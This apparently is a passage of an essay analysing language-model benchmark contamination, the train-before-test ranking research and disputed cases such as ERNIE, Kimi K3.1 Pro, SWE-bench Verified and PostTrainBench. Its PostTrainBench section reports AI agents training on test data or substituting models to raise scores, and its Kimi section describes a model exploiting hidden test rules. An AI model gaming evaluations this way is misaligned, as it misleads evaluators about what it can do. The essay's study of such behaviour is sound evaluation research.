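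The estimate for GSM8K is also less precise than it looks. In an appendix with a causal analysis of the same data, the part of the newer models' advantage that practice does not explain is estimated at zero, with a standard error of 3.2 points, so the data are still compatible with a lasting advantage of about 6 points. That analysis also assumes that the shared fine-tuning gave every model enough practice that more would make no difference.

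Equal preparation may not have been enough on harder benchmarks. The gap fell only from 3.6 points to 2.4 on MMLU Pro, and from 1.6 to 1.3 on the hardest MATH problems. MMLU Pro has ten options per question, while the practice questions mostly had four. When the researchers cut MMLU Pro to four options, equal preparation reduced the gap from 4.9 points to 1.6, and the remaining gap could be chance. So the preparation has to match the test quite closely, even in details unrelated to knowledge.

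Practice also explains part of emergence, in which an ability seems to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. Older models needed roughly 10²² operations of pretraining before they beat guessing on MMLU. After 64,000 practice examples, models with about a twentieth of that compute also beat guessing. The smaller models evidently knew some of the answers but couldn't handle the format.

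### Rankings that agree

Equal preparation also changed which models were ahead. Before it, Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2, and no model in the Pythia family did better than chance. Afterward, the three families performed about equally for the same compute. Models moved 4.8 places on average in the MMLU ranking, and one moved 16.

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) turned the correction into a general procedure. They took 61 models and 24 benchmarks that come with training data, and fine-tuned a copy of every model for every benchmark, making 1,464 copies. They then ranked the models on each benchmark to see how far the rankings agreed.

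Kendall's τ measures how similarly two benchmarks rank the same models. Leaving ties aside, it is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones about 0. Without the extra training, the average τ was 0.52, which means that two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of model pairs on average. With it, the average rose to 0.76, or 88% agreement. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between GSM8K and MathQA, the two mathematics tests, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

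Zhang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning did not create the agreement. Without using a benchmark, they measured how well each model predicts ordinary text written after its release. For base models, the ranking on this measure before any fine-tuning closely matched the benchmark rankings afterward, with a τ of 0.78. The extra training therefore seems to reveal an existing difference between models, which the paper calls potential.

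A large part of that difference is probably scale. The models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and a single factor that rises with pretraining compute accounts for 86% of the variation in scores after equal preparation, compared with 70% before. Someone choosing among models of similar size and cost learns less from this than the average suggests. The high agreement between mathematics and medicine rankings after equal preparation, at 0.77, is also a little worrying. It may mean that developers' specialties were only differences in practice, but it could also mean that a mathematics benchmark would fail to show when a developer had really built a better mathematical model.

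In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026), Hardt argues more broadly that rankings matter. Statisticians traditionally advised researchers to keep test data locked away, but machine learning researchers shared it freely, and benchmarks still drove progress. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) quotes him calling benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". According to the book's publisher, Hardt finds that the main scientific product of benchmarks is the ranking of models rather than the evaluation of any single model. Zhang and colleagues cite image recognition research in which small changes to the test data altered the scores considerably but left the order of the models mostly intact.

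Equal preparation resembles the earlier practice in which everyone used a benchmark's own training set, except that developers can still choose the rest of their data.

### The race for first place

Preparing every model equally might also change what developers do. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, study this as a game. The benchmark's designer moves first by choosing how much shared fine-tuning every model will get, possibly none. The developers then decide, all at once, how much practice for this benchmark to add. Each has a model of fixed capability, which the designer can't see. A developer's payoff is

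reward for its rank − cost of its practice.

The designer wants the final ranking to match the models' true capabilities, at the lowest cost.

The developers may not be able to reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody would gain by changing only their own. Suppose that without practice Ann's model would score 80% and Ben's 79%, that first place is worth $10 million more than second, and that Ben can overtake Ann with $1 million of practice. If neither practices, Ben should start. Ann then has reason to practice too, and each has reason to keep adding more until another round would cost Ben more than first place is worth. At that point Ben's best choice is to spend nothing, which means Ann no longer needs the practice she is paying for. Once she stops, Ben can overtake her for $1 million again.

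Chen and colleagues prove that this happens generally, given some assumptions. Practice must have diminishing returns, a more capable model must score higher after the same practice, and a weaker model must not find it easier to close the gap at higher scores. Under these conditions, any equilibrium ranks the models correctly. The developer in last place then gains nothing by practicing and stops, the one above no longer has to defend its place and stops too, and so on to the top. So the only possible equilibrium is one in which nobody practices. It exists only if, for every model below first place,

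cost of overtaking the next model ≥ extra reward for doing so.

The paper's abstract states without qualification that current benchmarks have no equilibrium, but the theorem proves this only for cases where at least one developer can overtake a rival for less than the higher rank is worth. That is plausible on a leaderboard where the top models are a point apart and customers notice who is first. The theorem also considers only developers who choose a fixed amount of practice, and does not rule out an equilibrium in which they choose the amount at random.

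Shared fine-tuning makes it harder for one model to overtake another, because every model has already made the easy gains. The researchers measured this on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, with five Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using size as a stand-in for capability. Without shared fine-tuning, one of the models could pass the next larger one after 18 training steps of eight examples each. After 3,000 shared steps, the quickest overtaking would take another 384,668 steps. If that much training costs more than a higher rank is worth, every developer's best choice is to skip the extra training, and the ranking is correct.

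The second number is an extrapolation from curves fitted to training runs of up to 3,000 steps. It lies more than a hundred times beyond anything the researchers observed. Even if it is ten times too high, overtaking would still have become about two thousand times harder.

I find the assumption of fixed capability more troubling. In the game, practice only raises the score on one benchmark. That describes learning to pick a letter well enough, but not practice on Countdown puzzles, which made a model better at contest mathematics and science questions. If practice for a benchmark builds ability that people want, a protocol that makes the practice pointless removes one reason to build that ability. Developers would still have other reasons, including their customers, but the game leaves these out. Chen and colleagues list noisy scores and uncertainty about competitors among the complications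 still to study, and call the protocol useful but imperfect.

The game also assumes that one correct ranking exists. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) studies how leaderboards based on users' preferences affect the variety of models on offer. It cites work showing that ranking models by their ordinary win rate can push developers toward similar products, while other ways of weighting wins can encourage them to specialize. A leaderboard could therefore rank models stably and accurately but still serve people with unusual needs badly.

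### Potential and product

The most obvious objection to equal preparation is that nobody uses the models it produces. A customer who opens a chatbot gets the model as its developer released it, and if that model handles multiple-choice questions badly, its ability to improve with more training is of little use to the customer. Zhang and colleagues agree, and say that equal preparation should complement direct testing, not replace it. They recommend it to people choosing a model to train further, because the released model's behavior matters less to them.

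Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tested models on real hospital cases, in which the model has to infer a diagnosis from a patient's history, examination and test results. Base models did poorly when tested directly, but after preparation their accuracy was comparable to that of human doctors. The score after preparation is the relevant one for a hospital that plans to adapt a model to its own records, while the score before preparation is relevant for a doctor who types a case into the original model. Both also need to know whether the diagnoses are good enough to rely on, which a ranking doesn't show.

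The procedure can also hide real skill that a developer built. The two developers in the AIME example started from identical models. If an evaluator trained both of their models on the same large collection of contest problems, the scores would probably end up close together, and close to that of the starting model after the same training. The evaluator would be measuring the shared starting model and would learn almost nothing about which developer had taught more mathematics.

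Wang and Heckel's main experiment compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model built for mathematics with versions that other teams had trained further. In those teams' reports, the trained versions were ahead by 27 points on average. Wang and Heckel then gave every model the same two rounds of reinforcement learning. The first used a single problem with its answer. The second used the benchmark's own problems without the answers, and rewarded a model for giving the answer that came up most often among its attempts. After this training the gap almost vanished, and Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning.

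That may be right, but the experiment is also consistent with the other teams having taught the model something useful that the two rounds quickly taught the original. Memorization could also have played a part. Wu and colleagues found that a Qwen2.5 mathematics model had memorized much of MATH-500, one of these benchmarks, and rewarding the most common answer would tend to strengthen any solutions it remembered. But Wang and Heckel saw a similar pattern with Llama models, which had shown little sign of such memorization, so it is unlikely to explain everything.

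DeepSeek's distilled models, which had learned from R1's solutions, kept a consistent lead after the same preparation, so the procedure doesn't erase everything a developer adds. A lead that survives is good evidence that the developer built something other models can't learn from brief training. If the lead disappears, it could have come from familiarity with the format or from mathematics that is easy to teach, and an evaluator would need other tests to tell which.

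### Closed models, agents and cost

An evaluator can't fine-tune a model without access to its parameters or a developer willing to do the training. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the parameters of their leading models secret, so the procedure is hardest to use on the models whose scores attract the most attention. Zhang and colleagues reply that in such cases "the problem is with the model provider", and that wider use of the procedure would reward companies for making their models easy to fine-tune. This is a reasonable view of how science should work, but a company whose closed model already leads the rankings has little to gain from a test that might remove its lead.

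Many benchmarks, including the AIME, also lack suitable training data. Zhang and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks supply some. Until they do, evaluators have to choose the data themselves, and their choice can greatly affect scores. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 worked solutions from each of four public collections, its score on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. With their own method, which uses a single example, the score varied by less than one point depending on the example chosen.

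The evaluator's training can make a model worse, as it did for several newer models in the 2025 study until the researchers reduced the size of each training adjustment. To check that this wasn't driving the MMLU result, they gave only the newer models the best of five settings, and the gap between newer and older models stayed within half a point of zero. Models trained with long runs of reinforcement learning may be more easily damaged, since imitating someone else's solutions can undo the learned behaviors that made them good.

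There is hardly any evidence about equal preparation for agents, which work through a task in many steps. Zhang and colleagues used mostly multiple-choice tests. They kept only two of the nine suitable benchmarks in which a model writes out its answer, because such tests are slow to run and too hard for the smallest models. A coding benchmark like DeepSWE would need hundreds or thousands of extra practice tasks, each with a repository and reliable hidden checks, and people could then dispute whether those tasks favored one model's way of working. Rewarding the most common answer would not solve this, because two correct changes to a large program are rarely identical.

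The computation required is a smaller difficulty for the models studied so far. Fine-tuning the 56 models took about 10,000 hours on H100 AI chips, compared with 400 hours to test them. Zhang and colleagues reduced the computation by training only a small set of parameters, though they suspect that this leaves some models incompletely prepared. They also argue that evaluators could run fewer benchmarks, since a ranking on one would largely predict the rankings on others. This is plausible for multiple-choice tests. But nobody has shown that one benchmark could replace several, even with every model prepared for it, for the largest models or for agents whose every practice attempt may take hours. In those cases, developers may also be the only ones able to afford the training.

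## Recent disputed cases and the evidence that would settle them

People who argue about a real model usually have one score, no control model, and no access to the training data, so it helps to begin with a case where the main fact is clear.

### A model that recites the test

HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems that OpenAI published in 2021. To test a base model on it, an evaluator normally shows the model a few solved examples, adds a new problem and stops the model once it has answered. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a test in which Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base was allowed to keep writing. After solving problem 66, the model wrote out problems 67 to 70 in order, with their official solutions, though none of them had been in its input. It also reproduced a typo, "examble". Over all the runs, it recited 96.3% of HumanEval's problems with their solutions, and 85.4%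 of the questions in OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science.

A model could learn a HumanEval problem from a web page that discusses it, but not which problem comes next in the file. Base models from DeepSeek and Tencent reproduced only 9.1% and 6.7% of HumanEval, which may be roughly what a model would learn from scattered copies on the web. A problem counted only if the question, any options and the official answer all matched, ignoring capitals and spacing. A match is weak evidence on WinoGrande, however, because its sentences come in nearly identical pairs.

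The team then counted every recited problem as wrong on all 20 benchmarks, the same correction that had cut ERNIE's GSM8K score to 17%. ERNIE's average dropped from 85.2% to 68.6%, and it went from first to last among four models. The DeepSeek and Tencent models each lost less than two points.

The 68.6% is a lower bound on what ERNIE would have scored without the leak, because it was calculated as if ERNIE would have solved none of the recited problems. On OpenBookQA, for instance, ERNIE recited 427 of the 500 questions, so its adjusted score could not exceed 14.6%. Its adjusted score was 14.2%, which means ERNIE answered 71 of the other 73 questions correctly.

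A fairer estimate is the score on the problems that the model did not recite, which can be worked out from the team's figures.

| Benchmark | Recited | Original score | Adjusted score | Score on recited problems | Score on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% | 100% | 100% (six problems) |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 99% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | 92% | 87% |
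| GPQA (main version) | 34.6% | 59.2% | 32.8% | 76% | 50% |

The leak seems to have helped most on GPQA, the graduate-level science questions. If ERNIE had done as well on the recited questions as on the rest, it would have scored about 50%, much like the other three models. By that estimate, the leak raised its score by 9 points, while the adjusted score subtracts 26. The same calculation gives only a few points on GSM8K and OpenBookQA. The recited GPQA questions might just be easier, which evaluators could check by seeing whether the other models also do better on them.

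These estimates and the lower bound assume that only the problems ERNIE recited had leaked, which is doubtful. HumanEval+ uses the same 164 problems as HumanEval with stricter tests. ERNIE recited nearly all of the HumanEval+ questions, but usually with solutions that differ from the official HumanEval+ ones, so the matching rule counted only 6.1% of the problems as leaked. When the team also counted problems as leaked if the model reproduced only the question, ERNIE's average fell to 60.9%.

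ERNIE's fall to last place also doesn't show that it is the weakest of the four models, because a lower bound can be far below the true value for one model and close to it for another. On the eleven benchmarks where it recited less than 5% of the problems, ERNIE averaged 83.7% before adjustment, while the other three averaged between 79.5% and 80.7%. ERNIE may well be a good model that was also trained on several tests, though some of those eleven benchmarks may have leaked in a form the method misses.

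This training breaks the source rule, which forbids test problems in the training data. The claim rule concerns what a score is still evidence for, and this HumanEval score can't support any statement about new programming problems. As with GSM8K, a replica of HumanEval would show how much ability remains. Only Baidu's records can show whether somebody included the test files on purpose.

### Lightly reworded questions

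In July 2026, it emerged that the developers of an open model had trained it on a lightly reworded version of GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA whose scores companies often quote in announcements. Michael Fromm replied for the team that they had followed the paraphrasing in Nvidia's datasets.

The method that caught ERNIE would probably miss training on lightly reworded test questions, because it doesn't count paraphrases. A light rewording keeps the same answer, so this training clearly breaks the source rule, even if a developer could say that the model never trained on the test questions as published. A version of the rule that allowed it would restrict almost no one.

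Fromm's answer is relevant to the intent rule, because a team that copies an established practice and says so when asked is less likely to have acted in bad faith. But the answer doesn't make the score better evidence. People read a GPQA Diamond score as a sign of how well a model can answer difficult science questions it hasn't seen, and this model had seen paraphrases of these questions.

His answer also leaves unclear how many models are affected. If Nvidia's datasets contain reworded test questions, every model trained on them is affected, and comparing those models with each other would not reveal the problem. If the team took only the technique from Nvidia and applied it to GPQA themselves, the problem is limited to their model. Anyone can check the datasets Nvidia has published by finding the training questions closest in meaning to each test question and having a scientist read the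 pairs.

Finding the questions would not show how much they raised the score, but comparing the model's results on Diamond with its results on the rest of GPQA could. GPQA's main version has 448 questions, 250 of which are not in Diamond. Suppose the model scores 70% on Diamond and 55% on the other 250, while comparable models score about 3 points higher on Diamond. The gap between the model's two scores is then 12 points larger than expected. The standard error of that gap is about 4.5 points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. This comparison works only if the team didn't also reword the other questions.

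The developers could get a more direct answer by repeating the relevant stage of training without the reworded questions and comparing the two models. This should be affordable for an open project, and the result would help other teams that use the same kind of data.

### Kimi and the hidden rules

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is a further-trained version of Kimi K3 (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Moonshot announced it in October 2026 and reported a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark in which an AI agent carries out jobs through a computer's command line and hidden tests check the result.

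On November 3, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research accused K3.1 Pro of knowing the hidden tests. According to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, they found that in 23.3% of its attempts, K3.1 Pro treated a rule that appears only in the hidden tests as part of its instructions, while Kimi K3 never did. One task, for example, asks for a four-part harmonization in the style of a Bach chorale without specifying how high or low each voice may go. When researchers asked K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks.

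The paper repeats the experiment in two ways. In the first, the models worked on the tasks as usual. In the second, the researchers wrote the start of the model's reasoning to get it to list its instructions. An automatic judge then looked for hidden rules that the model could not have read anywhere.

| | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a hidden rule while working normally | 9 of 63 | 1 of 63 |
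| Tasks with a hidden rule when listing instructions | 34 of 66 | 6 of 66 |

A difference as large as the first would occur by chance about one time in fifty, and one as large as the second practically never. But the counts depend on the judge, and the paper calls these cases only candidates.

The chorale example is weaker than it looks, because harmony textbooks give standard ranges for soprano, alto, tenor and bass. A model with musical knowledge that predicts an automatic check could also predict that the check uses those ranges. Asking a model to list instructions also makes it more likely to pad the list. Kimi K3 was presumably trained on the same textbooks and received the same request, so musical knowledge alone doesn't explain why the newer model stated so many more rules.

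In another task, the model had to calculate the radioactivity of a food sample. K3.1 Pro had a physical reason to make an additional correction but left it out because it wrongly reasoned that the instructions prohibited it. The value it submitted passed the hidden test. A model that was just good at guessing would have no obvious reason to invent a rule against a correction it had a physical reason to make. K3.1 Pro also kept following a hidden rule after Schaeffer and Räuker changed a task to contradict it, whereas a model that was only guessing should follow the written instructions.

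*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the two models as sharing a base and differing mainly in their later training. If so, any copy of the tests that entered pretraining from the web would have affected both models, and the later training must have either added the knowledge or made the model more likely to use what it already had. Moonshot said in its launch announcement, before the accusation, that the new model had received much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of tasks.

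Reinforcement learning could have taught the model these rules even if it never read the tests. If some of the practice tasks were Terminal-Bench tasks or close copies, with the same hidden tests deciding the reward, attempts that happened to follow a hidden rule would have earned rewards. Eventually the model might begin by stating the rule as a fact. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but it would fit the observation that the model mistakes the rules for instructions. Searching the training text for test files would not detect it.

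A more innocent possibility is that the model practiced on so many automatically checked tasks that it learned to predict what checks contain. That would be benchmaxxing at most, and some of the skill would be useful, since employers also leave requirements unstated. Or it may have trained on someone else's version of these tasks with more complete instructions. The source rule would forbid using the actual hidden tests, though its usual wording about training data doesn't clearly cover tests used only to assign rewards. How the model learned what the tests check hardly matters for the claim rule, because in any of these cases its score overstates how well it would do on a new job.

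The size of the overstatement is unknown. K3.1 Pro stated a hidden rule during normal work on nine of those 63 tasks. If it would have failed all nine without the rule, its score on the 63 tasks would fall by 14 points. But it might have passed some of the nine without the rule, and it may have failed others even with it. It may also have used hidden rules that it never wrote down.

Outsiders can separate knowledge from guessing by taking the tasks with unstated rules and replacing each rule with an equally reasonable one, such as a slightly different set of vocal ranges from another textbook. Neither rule would appear in the instructions. A good guesser should pass both versions about equally often, but a model that knows the old tests should do better on the old version. Kimi K3 would serve as the control, in case the new rules are harder to satisfy. To learn how the rules got into the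 model, somebody would have to compare the benchmark with Moonshot's practice tasks, including the programs that assigned the rewards.

### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 code-repair tasks, in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. In the preceding six months, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI blamed faulty tests and leaked solutions, and concluded that further gains would not show that models were improving at real programming. Leaks raise scores, especially on problems whose tests expect unstated details, while faulty tests usually lower them.

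OpenAI found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems it audited, or 59.4%. That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and these included many of the faulty ones. The 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. Of these, 49 had tests that require unstated details, 26 had tests for features that the request doesn't mention, and seven had other faults. One request describes a single error in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three.

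If nobody could pass the 82 faulty problems honestly, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best model scored less than three points below that, so models had almost no room left to improve on this test. The slow progress that OpenAI noticed is therefore weak evidence that models had stopped improving.

The first sign of a leak was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. These problems are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had gained in six months, though earlier models may have solved some of them too. One problem, from the Django project, has tests that require a new option called `edit_only`, which the request does not name. Yet the model's reasoning referred to Django adding an option of that name around version 4.1.

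That information was in Django's public release notes, which are not part of the benchmark. Read strictly, the source rule would allow a model to train on them, and programmers normally benefit from knowing a project's history. But that knowledge helps here because the benchmark's tasks repeat work that has already been done. When an employer wants a new feature, its release notes don't exist yet. Under the claim rule, the solution is therefore poor evidence of how well the model would do new work, even if it learned the name innocently.

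OpenAI also tried to make models recite the solutions. It gave GPT-5 the details of each problem, including the original repair, and up to 15 turns of conversation to draw those details out of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. A second model checked that GPT-5 had not given away too much. All three models reproduced parts of some problems or repairs, but OpenAI's published examples differ in strength:

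- Gemini, given little more than a problem's identification number, produced the exact changes to two lines of code. This is hard to explain without exposure to the repair.
- GPT-5.2 received a hint that a login function shouldn't consult the database when the username is missing. It proposed returning early if the username or password is missing, as the original repair does. A competent programmer could have guessed most of this.
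- Claude quoted a comment and several lines of code word for word. These lines were in the project before the repair, which deleted them, so the quotation mainly shows that the model knew the old code. Anyone working on the problem can read that code anyway.

This method can prove that a model has seen particular problems, but it can't show how many points that exposure added to the model's score. OpenAI says models are more likely to solve problems they have seen.

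The Decoder raised the possibility that OpenAI had a strategic motive, because a contaminated benchmark can make competitors look better than they are. But OpenAI also implicated its own model, and outsiders can repeat the recitation tests. Its findings about faulty problems are harder to check. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each problem, so nobody else can recalculate past scores without the faulty ones. He proposes that every leaderboard come with an audit trail, including a second score on the cleaner problems.

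SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI first recommended as the replacement and then rejected, gives a rough idea of how much progress was real. The best score on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In OpenAI's later audit, an automated review flagged 27.4% of the problems as broken, and human reviewers flagged 34.1%. Sound problems can therefore account for at most 66 to 73 points of the final score, so at least 7 to 14 points must have come from broken ones. The models may have remembered or guessed what those tests required, or the tests may have been too lenient, which was also a common fault.

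But much of the improvement was probably real. Broken problems can account for at most 34 of the 57 points gained, so at least 23 came from problems that the audit did not consider broken. OpenAI had also found far less leakage in SWE-bench Pro than in the older benchmark, and no model could reproduce a complete repair exactly. Some of these problems may have leaked since then, however, and Ganhotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic now mention signs of memorization in footnotes to their scores.

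OpenAI could settle part of the dispute over SWE-bench Verified by publishing its 138 verdicts, so that every developer could report a score without the faulty problems. To deal with the leaks, evaluators could collect bugs that the same 12 projects fixed after the newest model's training ended, and have programmers check the tests. If models that are far apart on the old benchmark are equally far apart on these bugs, the old difference reflected skill at this kind of repair, but if the difference mostly disappears, it didn't.

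### A contest with written rules

In the PostTrainBench contest, AI agents have ten hours to train a small model, and their assignment, unusually, is to raise its benchmark scores. The intent rule would count every participant as teaching to the benchmark, so the organizers had to specify which ways of raising a score they would not accept.

The blog post *To Train or To Game* describes rules that forbid an agent from training on test data or submitting a model other than the one it was supposed to train. If the organizers find either violation, they replace the run's result with the untrained model's score. Claude Opus 4.6 came first in the original results with an average of 23.2%, even though it had repeatedly lost points this way. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best result among agents that never broke the rules.

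The first prohibition is the source rule, which suits a contest because the organizers can inspect everything an agent did in ten hours and don't have to guess its intent. The second prohibition concerns whose work is being measured, like an exam rule against sending a substitute.

The penalty for training on the test may be too weak. Suppose honest training adds 5 points to a model's score and training on the test adds 40. An agent that gets caught receives the untrained model's score, so cheating yields a higher average score than honest training unless the organizers catch it more than seven times out of eight. If they also subtracted 40 points from the untrained model's score, catching it 44% of the time would be enough to remove that advantage. *To Train or To Game* suggests telling agents about severe penalties beforehand, so that they can consider them when choosing how to train.

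Even perfect enforcement would leave the hardest question open. An agent can write thousands of imitations of a benchmark's problems, as the second developer did with the AIME, or copy solutions from a stronger model, the shortcut that shash42 objected to. Neither method uses test data or a substituted model, so the rules permit a great deal of teaching to the benchmark. That is reasonable if the contest is meant to measure how well an agent can raise a given score, but the scores are much weaker evidence that agents can automate AI research.

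Some of the gains may also have been possible without training. The small models averaged 18.1% when shown a few solved examples, with no training. The winning agent, after ten hours of work, scored only 5.1 points higher. Examples help a base model mainly by showing it what kind of answer to give, so part of the agents' gains probably came from teaching the models the same thing more slowly.

GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, later took first place, and critics dispute what that result means. The logs of its runs should record which data it collected and whether any of it came from the tests or from a stronger model. If the data includes test problems, the written rules already settle the dispute. If GLM-5.2 only copied from a stronger model, it deserves first place under those rules, and the critics are objecting to the contest itself.

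The organizers could then rerun the leading agents without access to other models' solutions. An agent that keeps its lead is better at training models by other means. The organizers should also test the resulting small models on a replica of each benchmark, to see whether the agent improved the models' mathematics and programming or only their scores on the original benchmarks.

### Which disputes outsiders can settle

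The secrecy of training data is less of an obstacle to judging a score than to judging a developer's conduct.

| Dispute | What outsiders can find out | What requires someone's records |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE | How well it does on new problems | How the test files got into the training data |
| Reworded GPQA | Whether its lead is confined to the Diamond questions | What a copy trained without the reworded questions would score |
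| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Whether it does better on the old hidden rules than on equally reasonable new ones | Whether hidden tests served as training text or assigned rewards |
| SWE-bench Verified | Whether differences between models persist on recent bugs | Which problems OpenAI judged faulty, and which repairs each developer trained on |
| PostTrainBench | How the small models do on replicas | What data each agent used |

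Outsiders can sometimes prove a leak, as with ERNIE, but they can't prove there was none. A model that recites none of the benchmark may still have learned the answers from reworded copies or through rewards in training. A developer who denies an accusation therefore needs either good results on new problems, which would make any leak unimportant for most customers, or an independent search of the training data. A trusted auditor could keep the data private by comparing it with the benchmark on the developer's own computers and publishing only the matches. For Kimi, the auditor would also have to examine the practice tasks and the programs that check the answers.

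Complete records would not settle every dispute. PostTrainBench's organizers can see everything its agents did, but people can still disagree about whether copying a stronger model should count. That disagreement is about what the contest should measure, so the organizers have to settle it by changing the rules or stating more precisely what first place means.
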